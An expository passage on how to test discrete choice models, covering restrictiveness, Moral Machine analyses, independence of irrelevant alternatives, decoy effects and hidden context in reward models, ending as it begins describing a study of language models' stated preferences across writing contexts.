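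In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure a model's flexibility by fitting it to made-up data. The analyst first decides which patterns of answers are conceivable. For gambles, they required that the sure amount lie between the two prizes and never fall when the gamble gets better. They then drew 100 such patterns at random, fitted the model to each one, and divided its error by the naive baseline's error. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness. A model that can match every conceivable pattern scores 0, and one that never improves on the baseline scores 1.

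Prospect theory scored only 0.29 on the gambles, meaning it was 71% complete on randomly generated patterns. That makes its 95% on people's real answers much less impressive. The score depends on which patterns the analyst counts as conceivable, but the average score stayed between 0.17 and 0.41 under moderate changes to the random patterns.

The same researchers also studied simple games in which each player picks one of three actions. One model with a single adjustable number assumes that people favour actions that do well against an opponent who chooses at random. It was 73% complete on real play but only 7% complete on average when fitted to made-up play, which gives it a restrictiveness of 0.93. It is less complete than prospect theory, but its fit to real behaviour is stronger evidence for the model because it is more restrictive.

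Counting a model's weights is a poor substitute for this test. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two theories of gambling that have two weights each. In expected utility theory, both weights mainly control how quickly extra money loses its value, so they partly duplicate each other. In the rival theory, they control separate aspects of how people distort probabilities, which lets the theory match many more patterns. Cueva simulated answers from people who followed expected utility theory, added noise, and checked how often each selection method identified the right theory. Two common criteria that penalise a model for its number of weights were right 48% of the time, no better than chance. Repeated held-out tests were right only 68% of the time, and a method that penalises each theory for the range of data it could fit was right 99% of the time. So the formula that wins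 a held-out test can be the wrong one, even inside the fitted range.

A stricter test is to fix the weights before seeing the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, took the weights for three theories from values that earlier studies support and used them to predict the Zurich students' answers. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it has when fitted to those answers. Expected utility theory kept 85%, though its fitted completeness was much lower, and disappointment aversion kept 3%. These percentages are more relevant than the fitted scores to anyone who plans to reuse old weights, because they show how much of a theory's success depends on adjusting it to each new data set.

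### The Moral Machine

The most detailed attempt to find out what a simple moral choice model misses uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that has collected about 40 million decisions. Visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car should kill when it cannot spare both. The groups include 20 kinds of character, such as girls, old men, female doctors, criminals and dogs, and pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally.

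Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, reduced these dilemmas to 18 dimensions such as "old", "female" and "doctor". A female doctor's value is then the sum of the weights on the dimensions that apply to her. Each person has their own weights, but the model assumes that these vary around the average of the person's group, so a handful of answers is enough for a reasonable guess about someone. Kim and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the next five. Using shared dimensions predicted better than giving each character a separate weight, and allowing for individual differences within a group improved the predictions further. The model also helped predict response times, which it was not fitted to, since people took longer over dilemmas for which its prediction was close to 50–50.

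Kim and colleagues compared simple models with one another, which can't reveal a pattern that all of them miss. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a neural network to look for such patterns in the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their choice model had 22 weights, one for each character, one for making the car swerve and one for crossing illegally. The network received the same information and had more than 3,000 adjustable numbers. The choice model predicted decisions in new dilemmas better when the samples were small, but the network did better with large samples, predicting 76.8% of decisions correctly compared with the choice model's 75.6%.

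The choice model fit well by the usual standard. It achieved 96% of the network's improvement over a coin flip, so it was 96% complete if we treat the network as the best achievable. Agrawal and colleagues also calculated that someone who knew the most common answer to every dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time. With that as the ceiling, the model was 84% complete. That ceiling is too high because they calculated it from the same answers they tested it on, so the true figure is probably between 84% and 96%.

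The obvious way to improve such a model is to look at the dilemmas where it misses the data by most. Agrawal and colleagues show why this goes wrong in a huge data set. Suppose that the observed share of people who choose to save one side is the true share, f, plus random noise with variance σ². If the choice model predicts g, the expected squared gap between model and data is

E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term is the model's real error, and the second is noise unrelated to the model. In a very large set of dilemmas, some will have extreme noise, and these will tend to top the list of misses. A neural network learns from many similar dilemmas, so its predictions smooth out much of the noise. Roughly speaking, once the network's error is smaller than the noise, comparing the choice model with the network is a better guide to the choice model's real mistakes than comparing it with the data.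 Agrawal and colleagues call the method "scientific regret minimization" because researchers should regret only avoidable errors.

The largest miss in the raw data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for four people and could swerve to kill a dog and three cats instead. Of 649 respondents, 99.4% chose to kill the people, while the choice model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 other dilemmas of the same kind, and in each of them between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the people. They treat the 99.4% as noise. Ordinary sampling error could hardly produce this from 649 independent answers, so a recording fault or repeated answers from the same source seem more likely. In either case, changing the model to fit this dilemma would have made it worse.

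The largest gaps between the choice model and the network came from dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally and an animal was crossing legally. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier version of the study, describes one in which a car is heading for a pregnant woman and would have to swerve into a cat to spare her. The choice model predicted that 41% of respondents would save the woman, and the network predicted 80%. The actual figure was 78%. The choice model subtracted one fixed penalty for crossing illegally and another for making the car swerve, and together these outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. Respondents mostly ignored both considerations when choosing between a human and an animal.

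Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that favours humans whenever a dilemma sets them against animals. A similar group of errors led them to add a rule that favours the young over the old. They then added four more, for dilemmas that contrast men with women, fit people with fat people, high with low status, and larger with smaller groups. In the earlier version, these six rules closed most of the gap, raising accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1% when the network's was 77.4%. In the later version they closed about a third of it, and the researchers had to repeat the procedure to close the rest:

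| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Original 22 weights | 75.6% |
| With the six rules | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two conditions | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The final model matches the network, and a reader can still inspect every weight in it.

Patterns found this way can be accidents of the data, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their discoveries in preregistered experiments on about 2,000 new people. The first was that the rule favouring humans over animals is weaker for criminals. In all 18 comparisons, respondents saved criminals from the car less often than other people when the alternative was a dog, as predicted. The second was that respondents excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. Three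 of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. The third was about how people judge pedestrians when there is no crossing signal, and all eight of its predictions were correct.

These results are good evidence that the network had learned real features of how people answer such dilemmas. But a network that smooths over noise will also smooth over a real exception that occurs in only a few dilemmas, and the researcher will then dismiss that exception as noise.

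### Models that follow people's own rules

Agrawal and colleagues improved their model by adding features. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) instead changed how a model uses the features it has. In interviews about kidney allocation, some people had described shortcuts, such as asking only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. A model that adds a fixed weight for each dependent can't represent this shortcut.

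Their model first learns an "editing rule" for each feature. The rule might ignore the feature, count it only above some threshold, or give less and less credit for each additional unit. It can also depend on another feature. The model then adds up the edited features and compares the two patients, usually with the same S-shaped formula as the logit model.

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 55 people in two studies of kidney decisions. These models predicted 90% of held-out answers correctly in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for an ordinary logit model. In the new model for one participant, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. It predicted this person's answers with 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for the logit model, a difference well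 within the variation between repeated tests.

Like the linear and flat formulas for years of life, the two kinds of model can fit the survey equally well and disagree outside its range. Suppose that every patient in the invented kidney survey had either no dependents or two. A threshold rule that adds 0.60 for having any dependents then fits exactly as well as a rule that adds 0.30 for each one. But the two rules disagree about a choice between patient A, who would gain 20 years and has no dependents, and a patient who would gain 10 years and has 12 dependents. The rule that counts each dependent predicts that 93% of people will choose the patient with 12 dependents, while the threshold rule predicts 40%.

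Knowing which rule people follow would therefore be very useful for extrapolation. Cousins and colleagues also tested their method on simulated decision-makers whose rules they had written, and it recovered the thresholds. Nobody knows the true rules real people follow, and the learned rules also reflect the researchers' assumption that more of a given feature always pushes the decision in the same direction. The held-out answers were a random sample of each person's decisions, so it is still an open question whether these models predict better for unfamiliar patients.

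### Models more consistent than the people they describe

A model can also match its data too closely. In *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, Sifar and Srivastava (2022) asked 58 people to choose between gambles and sure amounts, and repeated some of the questions a week or more later. The share of people who took each gamble in the first round had a correlation of 0.85 with the share in the second. The predictions of leading models in published forecasting tournaments had correlated more strongly than that with people's choices, at 0.92 to 0.95.

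The model's predictions are less accurate on another day. When Sifar and Srivastava fitted one tournament's winning model to all the first-time answers, its predictions correlated with them at 0.93. When they fitted it to one round and predicted the other, the correlation was 0.84 in one direction and 0.87 in the other. Such a drop is mathematically unavoidable for a model that fits one round closely enough, since a model that matched the first round perfectly would correlate with the second at exactly 0.85.

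Sifar and Srivastava's suggested benchmark of 0.85, the correlation between the two rounds, is too strict. They argue that models which exceed it may be fitting accidents of a particular data set. But if the rounds differ only by independent noise of equal size, a model that predicted the true share for every gamble would have a correlation of about 0.92 with each round, the square root of 0.85. This is higher than the correlation between the rounds because the model's predictions would contain no noise. A score of 0.92 is therefore no evidence of overfitting, though a score well above it would be suspicious in a similar experiment. The correlation between rounds may also be lower partly because a single round has fewer answers to each gamble.

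Despite these objections, researchers can still learn from asking some of the kidney respondents the same questions again a week later. The new answers show how much of the model's fit reflects people's lasting preferences and how much reflects the day they were asked, and whether a model could predict individuals' choices better. In Sifar and Srivastava's data, simple models predicted the share of people choosing each option about as well as the retest did, but people's own earlier answers predicted their individual choices much better than any of the tournament models did.

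### Rare options inside an average

All of these scores are averages over the options the researcher included, so a different selection can change them a great deal. Fudenberg and colleagues found that one model of play in games was 68% complete on games where no action was always worse than another, but 97% complete on games where one action did much better than the rest against a random opponent. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rose from 0.29 to 0.50 when Fudenberg, Gao and Liang replaced two-outcome gambles with three-outcome ones.

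A model can also do well on average and still fail badly on some kinds of pairs. The kidney model with 92% completeness was wrong 27% of the time, when the lowest achievable error was 25%. Suppose one pair in 50 includes a child with many years to gain, and the model picks the less popular patient in all of these pairs. If respondents agree 95% of the time about such pairs, the model gets about 95% of their answers wrong, but this adds only 1.8 percentage points to its overall error. On the other 49 pairs, it would be almost as accurate as any model could be.

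The hospital then opens a children's ward, and half of the pairs now include such a child. Nobody has changed their mind about any patient, but the model's error rises to about 60%, worse than flipping a coin. The lowest achievable error falls to about 15% because people agree so strongly about the children. The model's completeness is now about −30%.

The researcher could have caught this failure by calculating completeness separately for pairs with children, if the survey had enough of them. The researcher can't calculate completeness for patients who were not in the survey. Restrictiveness doesn't help with those patients either, because the made-up answers used to measure it are about the same patients as the real answers.

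## Testing whether choices depend on the other options

Every question in the kidney survey offered a choice between two patients. A hospital with one kidney often has more than two people waiting for it, so applying the survey's weights there means extrapolating to choices among more options, even if every patient on the list resembles someone in the survey. The logit model justifies this extrapolation by assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options stay the same regardless of the other options available.

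### The assumption in the formula

In the logit formula, every option's probability has the same denominator, which cancels out of the odds between two options:

P(A) / P(B) = e^u(A) / e^u(B) = e^(u(A) − u(B))

If patients A and B have utilities of 2.0 and 1.6, the odds of choosing A over B are about 1.5 to 1, whatever other options are available. Luce proved the converse, that choice probabilities satisfying IIA always fit this formula with some set of utilities. Testing IIA therefore tests the formula itself, but not the features that go into utility.

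The standard counterexample, given in TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, involves buses of two colours. Suppose that half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. All three options have the same utility, so the logit model predicts that one third of commuters will choose each, which means a third of the drivers would switch to a bus. The drivers are much more likely to keep driving while the bus passengers divide between the two buses, giving 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. The odds between the car and the red bus would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

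The same thing can happen on a waiting list. If a second patient just like B joins A and B, the logit model predicts that A's share of choices falls from 60% to 43%. But people who chose A over B have no obvious reason to choose the new patient over A.

### Correlated tastes

The logit formula requires the random terms in people's utilities to be independent across options. The two buses break this requirement because any unrecorded reason to like one, such as hating to park, is also a reason to like the other.

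One repair is the nested logit model, which Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, introduces with the bus example. The analyst puts similar options into a group, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 describes how far their random terms differ. With two identical buses and an equally good car, the car's share is

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

The share is one third at λ = 1, as in the logit model, and 41% at λ = 0.5. It approaches one half as λ approaches 0.

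Even when tastes are correlated, each commuter may have stable values and rank the options in the same order on every menu. Only the summary of the population is then wrong, but the error can be large enough to reverse the ranking. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine that 60% of people want one kind of answer from a chatbot and 40% want another. If each menu has two equivalent answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A logit model fitted to these menus gives the less popular kind the higher reward, by ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29. If the model is fitted to pairs with one answer of each kind, it gives the popular kind the higher reward, by ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41.

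Xu and colleagues then trained real reward models on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel prize. Their annotators, simulated with GPT-4, chose an answer written by GPT-4 over a terser one by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time, however many answers were on the menu. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs after training on pairs, but in less than half after training on menus with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer.

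Asking only about pairs does not remove the problem. Suppose that 45% of respondents rank three new patients in the order D, F, E, another 45% rank them E, D, F, and the remaining 10% rank them E, F, D. In a survey about D and E alone, respondents choose E 55% of the time, so the fitted logit model gives E the higher utility. If the survey instead covers all three pairs equally often, respondents choose D over F 90% of the time. D then wins 67.5% of its comparisons and E wins 55%, so the model gives D the highest utility, even though the respondents' rankings are the same in both surveys.

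This happens because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed, a logit model fitted to balanced pairs ranks options by their average win rate. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a reversal of this kind in a simulation of RLHF. The trained system almost always produced the option the majority preferred when the data contained only two options, but after a third was added, it almost always produced the other of the original two.

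Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that near-duplicates distort rewards in a similar way, since an option that beats a duplicated rival is credited with several wins. They propose a fit that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, and its rewards changed less than the standard ones when they added near-copies to a small data set. They also prove that if a population contains just two kinds of people, no method can guarantee a good estimate of their average reward from choices between pairs, even with unlimited data. To estimate that average, and not just forecast votes, an analyst needs to know who gave which answers or make further assumptions.

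### Decoys

Correlated tastes cannot explain every failure of IIA. In an experiment by Simonson and Tversky, described in *Deviations of rational choice*, one group chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and another group could also choose a plain pen:

| Menu | Six dollars | Nice pen | Plain pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 64% | 36% | – |
| Three options | 52% | 46% | 2% |

Hardly anyone wanted the plain pen, but adding it made the nice pen more popular. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and they call the plain pen a decoy. The effect violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't raise the share of people who choose any option already available. Regularity is a weaker rule than IIA.

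No random utility model can reproduce this. In such a model, each person has a utility for every option at the moment of choosing and picks the option with the highest utility. When a new option is added, some people may switch to it, but nobody who preferred the money would switch to the nice pen. This holds for any mixture of tastes and any correlation between the random terms, so the nested logit model can't reproduce the result either.

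The compromise effect can also break regularity. Suppose people choose between patient A, who would gain 20 years and has no dependents, and patient B, who would gain 10 years and has two. Adding a third patient, who would gain 2 years and has five dependents, makes B the middle option, and some people who had favoured A might then see B as the reasonable choice.

Researchers disagree about how common these effects are outside the laboratory. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) notes that the attraction effect has been reported in consumers, monkeys, honeybees and slime moulds, but that a careful test with films found no effect. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) also argues that its scope is restricted. In Rath and colleagues' experiments, people judged the sizes of shapes. The effect appeared with star shapes,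 where the decoy was clearly worse than one option and much harder to tell from the other. It disappeared with rectangles in the same triangular layout, where this difference in difficulty was smaller. The effect is real, but a researcher can't assume that it will appear, or have the same size, in a new setting.

Moral choices can depend on the menu too. Most people say they would redirect a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone into its path to save the five. *Trolley problems in context* put both actions on one menu, along with doing nothing. Actions that save more lives could then become less attractive, whereas simple readings of current theories predicted either no change or more attention to the number of lives lost. In *Exploiting a cognitive bias promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, players of a repeated prisoner's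 dilemma cooperated more when they could also reward their partner, although they rarely used that option. This is weaker evidence of a menu effect, because their partner could also reward them, which may have changed which choices were sensible.

Decoys are a more serious problem than correlated tastes for someone who wants to read the weights as values. If adding a hopeless candidate to the waiting list makes people favour B over A, either people's values depend on who else is waiting, or at least one of the two menus led some of them to choose against their values.

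### Stable values and difficult comparisons

Some researchers defend the second reading. They argue that people have stable utilities but limited ability to work them out, and use the other options as evidence.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give a simple version. Suppose x is better than y and y is better than z. A person can tell that y is better than z but has no idea how x compares with either. Offered only x and y, the person guesses. When z is also visible, the person knows that y is better than something but doesn't know whether x is, so the person reasonably infers from this incomplete information that y is the safer choice and picks it over the better option, x.

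In Shubatt and Yang's model, a comparison is easier when the difference in utility is large relative to the sum of the differences on each feature. A is ahead of B by 1.0 on years and behind by 0.6 on dependents, so the ratio is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. A third patient, who would gain 16 years and has no dependents, has the same utility as B, 1.6. But the ratio for A and this patient is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, the highest possible, because A is better on one feature and equal on the other. The logit model predicts that 40% of people will choose the other patient over A in both cases. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts that people will be divided in the first case and nearly unanimous in the second, which seems far more plausible.

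The model does well on Fudenberg and colleagues' measures of completeness and restrictiveness. It was 70% complete for products with several features and more than 90% complete for gambles and delayed payments, where it was also more restrictive than the leading models. It also made predictions that could easily have been wrong. When people state the sure amount that is worth as much as a gamble, they usually seem to give small probabilities too much weight. The model predicts the opposite pattern when people instead state the probability that would make a gamble worth a given sure amount, and Shubatt and Yang found that pattern.

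If this account is right, comparisons of two options are the best source of weights. In the model, people make errors on pairs but still choose the better option more often than not, while larger menus shift their choices systematically in one direction. However, the model assumes that people have stable utilities and start with no bias towards either option. A theory in which the decoy changes what people want could explain many of the same choices.

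### Four ways to test

A researcher whose data come from menus of three or more options can start with the test proposed by McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*. The researcher fits the model to all the choices, then removes one option from the data along with everyone who chose it, and fits the model again. Under IIA, both fits estimate the same weights, and the first is more precise. For a single weight, the test statistic is

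(difference between the estimates)² / (difference between their variances)

Suppose that the weight per year is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.010 in the full data, and 0.13 with a standard error of 0.015 after the removal. The statistic is 0.0009 / 0.000125 = 7.2. If IIA held, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the researcher would reject IIA. With several weights, the calculation uses all their variances and covariances.

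*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reviews simulations in which this test and similar ones often rejected data that satisfied IIA, even in very large samples, and often failed to reject data that violated it. Deleting an option from the data also differs from taking it off the menu, because the remaining respondents all saw that option when they chose. If the same decoy was on every menu, it influenced both sets of estimates, and the test may not detect its effect.

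Alternatively, the researcher can fit a more general model that includes the logit model as a special case. For the buses, this means estimating λ instead of fixing it at 1. If the log-likelihood improves from −645 to −640, twice the improvement is 10, which is above the same threshold of 3.84. This test works best when the researcher has already guessed which options belong together. Comparing a logit with a nested logit model can't establish a decoy effect, since neither model can produce one.

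When the researcher can collect new answers, a better test is to randomly assign respondents to choose between A and B alone or with a third patient. The third patient could be a near-copy of B, someone slightly worse than B in every respect, or someone more extreme than B, since each tests for a different failure. To test IIA, the researcher looks only at people who chose A or B and compares A's share across menus. To test regularity, the researcher checks whether adding the third patient raised A's or B's share of all the answers. With 1,000 people per menu, the standard error of a difference between two shares is about 2 percentage points. A shift of 10 points, like that for the nice pen, would be obvious, but the study could easily miss a shift of 3.

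Researchers can also use data on pairs to check the logit model without collecting more. Under the model, the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the example with D, E and F, the odds are 55 to 45 for E over D and 9 to 1 for D over F. The model therefore implies odds of 11 to 1 for E over F, so 92% should choose E, but only 55% do. A failure this large suggests that the respondents belong to groups with different priorities. Passing the check is weaker evidence for the model, because the check doesn't involve any menu of three.

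### How much data a general test needs

Twenty options can form more than a million different menus, and people could depart from IIA on any of them. Seshadri and Ugander asked how many observed choices a test would need to detect violations of a given size wherever they occur. They proved that this number grows at least in proportion to the square root of the combined size of all the menus under study, apart from factors that depend on how the menus overlap. If the study covers every possible menu, the number of choices needed grows exponentially with the number of options. For pairs alone, the lower bound grows only in proportion to the number of options.

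These are worst-case results. A researcher who suspects a particular decoy can test for it with a few hundred or a few thousand people. But a general test that finds nothing supports IIA only for the menus in the data, and only against violations large enough for the sample to reveal. If the kidney survey used pairs and menus of three, passing every test would be little evidence that IIA holds for a waiting list of 17. The researcher should therefore report which menus the test covered and how large a shift it could have detected.

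### Models that include the menu

The logit formula can accommodate any menu effect if each option's utility may depend on the whole menu. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, organise this dependence by writing the utility of option j on menu S as a sum:

u(j, S) = base utility of j + effects of each other option + effects of each pair of other options + …

A decoy raises the utility of the option it resembles, while a close substitute lowers it. In the compromise effect, two extreme options together raise the utility of the one between them. DeepHalo is a neural network that learns these effects from the options' features, and the analyst can limit how many options interact at once.

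Zhang and colleagues compared it with many other models on travel choices in London and hotel bookings on Expedia. The table converts three of their results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the option a person actually chose:

| Model | London trips | Hotel bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 42% | 7.2% |
| RUMnet, a neural network without menu effects | 51% | 7.6% |
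| DeepHalo | 53% | 8.0% |

Menu effects seem to help, but much of the improvement over the logit model comes from using each option's features more flexibly. On this measure's original logarithmic scale, RUMnet achieves about four fifths of DeepHalo's gain for the London trips and half of it for the hotels through this alone.

These tests used held-out choices from the same data sets, so they do not show that DeepHalo is safer in a new domain. There is reason to doubt it, because without a limit on menu effects DeepHalo can match any pattern of choices. It may learn a decoy effect from hotel choices and apply it to films, where the effect might not exist. It also does not isolate people's values. Zhang and colleagues note that, without further constraints, choices determine only certain differences between the terms of the sum, so the "base utility" is partly a matter of convention.

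A model with a theory of why menus matter may do better. De Peuter and colleagues built one on the idea that people see noisy estimates of each option's utility and make noisy comparisons between features. They fitted it to choices about which of two voting districts was more compact, alongside a Bradley–Terry model and a "context logit" model that learns from the data how the weights shift with the menu. They then checked whether the fitted utilities put larger sets of districts in the same order as separate groups of people had:

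| Model | Error on held-out pairs (lower is better) | Agreement with rankings (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Context logit | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| Noisy comparisons | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Noisy comparisons plus learned shifts | 3,276 | 0.53 |

The context logit model predicted held-out pairs better than the noisy-comparison model did, but its utilities agreed much less with the rankings. Someone who plans to extrapolate should look for this kind of evidence, because the rankings came from a different task. However, there were only six sets of rankings, all of a geometric property that people could judge by eye. The noisy-comparison model also works only if every menu is the same size, so a hospital could use its utilities to order a waiting list but couldn't use the model to predict choices from lists of varying length.

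## Testing whether unrecorded circumstances drive the choices

Unlike the other patients on a menu, many influences on a choice don't appear in the data. Suppose a researcher told half of the kidney respondents to save as many years of life as possible and the other half to be fair, then pooled their answers without recording who got which instructions. The fitted weights would describe a mixture of two tasks, and they could predict choices poorly if a hospital gave everyone the same instructions.

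### Where hidden context comes from

Siththaranjan and colleagues call such influences hidden context and describe four sources. The chooser may respond to something the model leaves out, such as the day of the week. The data may mix objectives, as with the two sets of instructions. The answers may come from different people with different priorities. One person's judgement may also be noisy or irrational, so the same option seems better at one moment than another.

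Their main example is a chatbot that advises American school students about college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A reward model fitted to everyone's feedback gives information about the grant a low score, although the poorer users badly need it. That score would be even less suitable at a school where most students are poor.

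Some hidden context does little harm. Suppose it adds an independent random amount to each option's utility, drawn from the same distribution for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under a mild further condition, the fitted model then ranks the options by average utility. Problems arise when the context affects some options more than others, as a family's income does with the Pell Grant.

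### What the fitted ranking measures

A Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single utility even when people's utilities differ. When they do differ, the fitted utilities rank the options by their average win rate, as the example with patients D, E and F showed. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this average the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule. They prove this ranking result assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any utility.

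Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the option that wins more often must have the higher utility at the best fit. At that fit, no small change to any option's utility can improve the likelihood, so each option's average win rate in the model must equal its average win rate in the data. Since the model's average rises with the option's utility, a higher win rate requires a higher utility. They trace the equation between the two win rates back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

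Suppose that 55% of choosers prefer patient A to patient B by 1 unit of utility, 45% prefer B to A by 10 units, and everyone picks the patient they prefer. If a unit means the same for everyone, B's average utility is higher by 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 1 = 3.95. But the answers record only which patient people prefer, not how strongly. A wins 55% of the comparisons, so the fitted model gives A a higher value than B, by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.

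The result also depends on how noisy each person's choices are. If everyone in this example followed the logit formula, the first group would pick A only 73% of the time and the second group would almost never pick it. A's share would fall to 40%, and the fitted model would rank B first.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that more data of the same kind would not always reveal the average utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two populations. In the first, half of the people put B above A by 3 units and half put B below A by 1. In the second, half put B above A by 1 and half put B below A by 3. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, but B has the higher average utility in the first and the lower in the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a related example from two equally common types of people who each follow the Bradley–Terry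 formula.

Now add a third patient, C. The 55% rank the patients A, B, C, and the 45% rank them B, C, A. If the survey covers all three pairs equally often, the results are:

| Patient | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

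B now ranks first, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. The fitted model predicts that 63% of people would choose B over A, but only 45% do.

The ranking also depends on how often C appears. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem covers any way of sampling the options and gives common opponents more weight in the average. Suppose each question pairs two patients drawn independently at random, and A and B are equally common. Then A ranks first if C makes up less than a tenth of the draws, and B ranks first if C makes up more.

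The ranking also depends on the mix of people choosing. If the first group made up 70% of choosers instead of 55%, A would score 0.70 and B 0.65, so A would rank first even with all three patients equally common. A researcher chooses the patients and respondents for a survey, and their mix may differ from that of the patients and public a hospital has to serve. The fitted ranking can therefore be wrong for the hospital even if every individual's values stay the same.

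Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would drop to 0.45 and A would be first again. So respondents' beliefs about a survey's purpose can also be a hidden context.

The kidney model has only two weights, so it can't assign each patient an arbitrary utility, and the Borda theorem holds for it only approximately. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes such a fit as the closest the model can come to the true choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some populations, a fitted model that adds up weighted features ranks two options the wrong way round even though everyone prefers the same one. This can happen because the same few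 weights are used for every comparison, and weights that suit most comparisons can get a unanimous one wrong.

### Fitting each context separately

For the most direct test, the researcher starts by listing circumstances that might matter, such as the respondent's country, the wording of the instructions and whether the respondent is a doctor. The researcher then records these with every answer and asks about the same pairs of patients in each context, because different pairs could produce different weights even if the context had no effect. Where possible, the researcher assigns the context at random. This works for instructions but not for countries, so a difference between British and Japanese respondents could be due to age or religion.

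The researcher next fits the model in each context and compares the rankings and ratios of the weights. Comparing the sizes of the weights can mislead because they also depend on how much noise there is in the choices, as Swait and Louviere (1993) warn in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*.

*Discrete choice models* (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2016) turns this comparison into a formal test with three fits. The first estimates separate weights for each group, the second estimates one set of weights for everyone, and the third estimates one set plus a scale factor that multiplies all of one group's weights. The researcher compares the second and third fits with the first, using the same log-likelihood test as for the nested logit model. If the second fit fails and the third passes, researchers usually conclude that the groups have the same preferences but different amounts of noise.

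Davis and colleagues show how this conclusion can be wrong. In a survey of 318 people about ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife, they treated the 68 who seemed to have answered at random as a separate group. The test rejected identical weights for everyone, with a statistic of 209 against a threshold of 11.1. When they gave the random group its own scale factor, the statistic was 8.3 against a threshold of 9.5, so the test did not reject the hypothesis that both groups had the same preferences. The shared weights could fit the random group only because its estimated scale factor was practically zero, which shrank every weight to almost nothing.

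A researcher would probably notice a scale factor of zero, but the test can also fail when the scale factor looks ordinary. Davis and colleagues also simulated two groups of 5,000 choosers. One group cared about all four features of the options, while the other was noisier and ignored two of them. The estimated scale factor was an unremarkable 0.32, and the test did not detect the difference in preferences (p = 0.9995). Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of shared preferences when one group is much noisier, and the researcher should report each group's weights with their margins of error.

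Small groups can also differ by chance. To find out how much, the researcher can shuffle the context labels among the respondents, keeping each person's answers together, and repeat the separate fits. If 9 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the one in the original data, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) uses this kind of shuffle to test whether demographic traits explain hidden differences between consumers.

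If the contexts differ, the separate fits are still useful for forecasting. Suppose doctors made up 10% of the survey and will make up 60% of a hospital's committee. The researcher can predict the committee's choices by weighting the doctors' model 60% and the other model 40%. This corrects for the new mix, but only if doctors on the committee choose as the doctors in the survey did.

### The same test on language models

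Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, applied the separate-fit test to the stated preferences of five language models. The models chose between pairs of 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in a particular region, receiving a sum of money or preventing their own shutdown. They made these choices in five contexts, either in answer to a bare question or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a video script or a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues collected 122,500 choices from each model and fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

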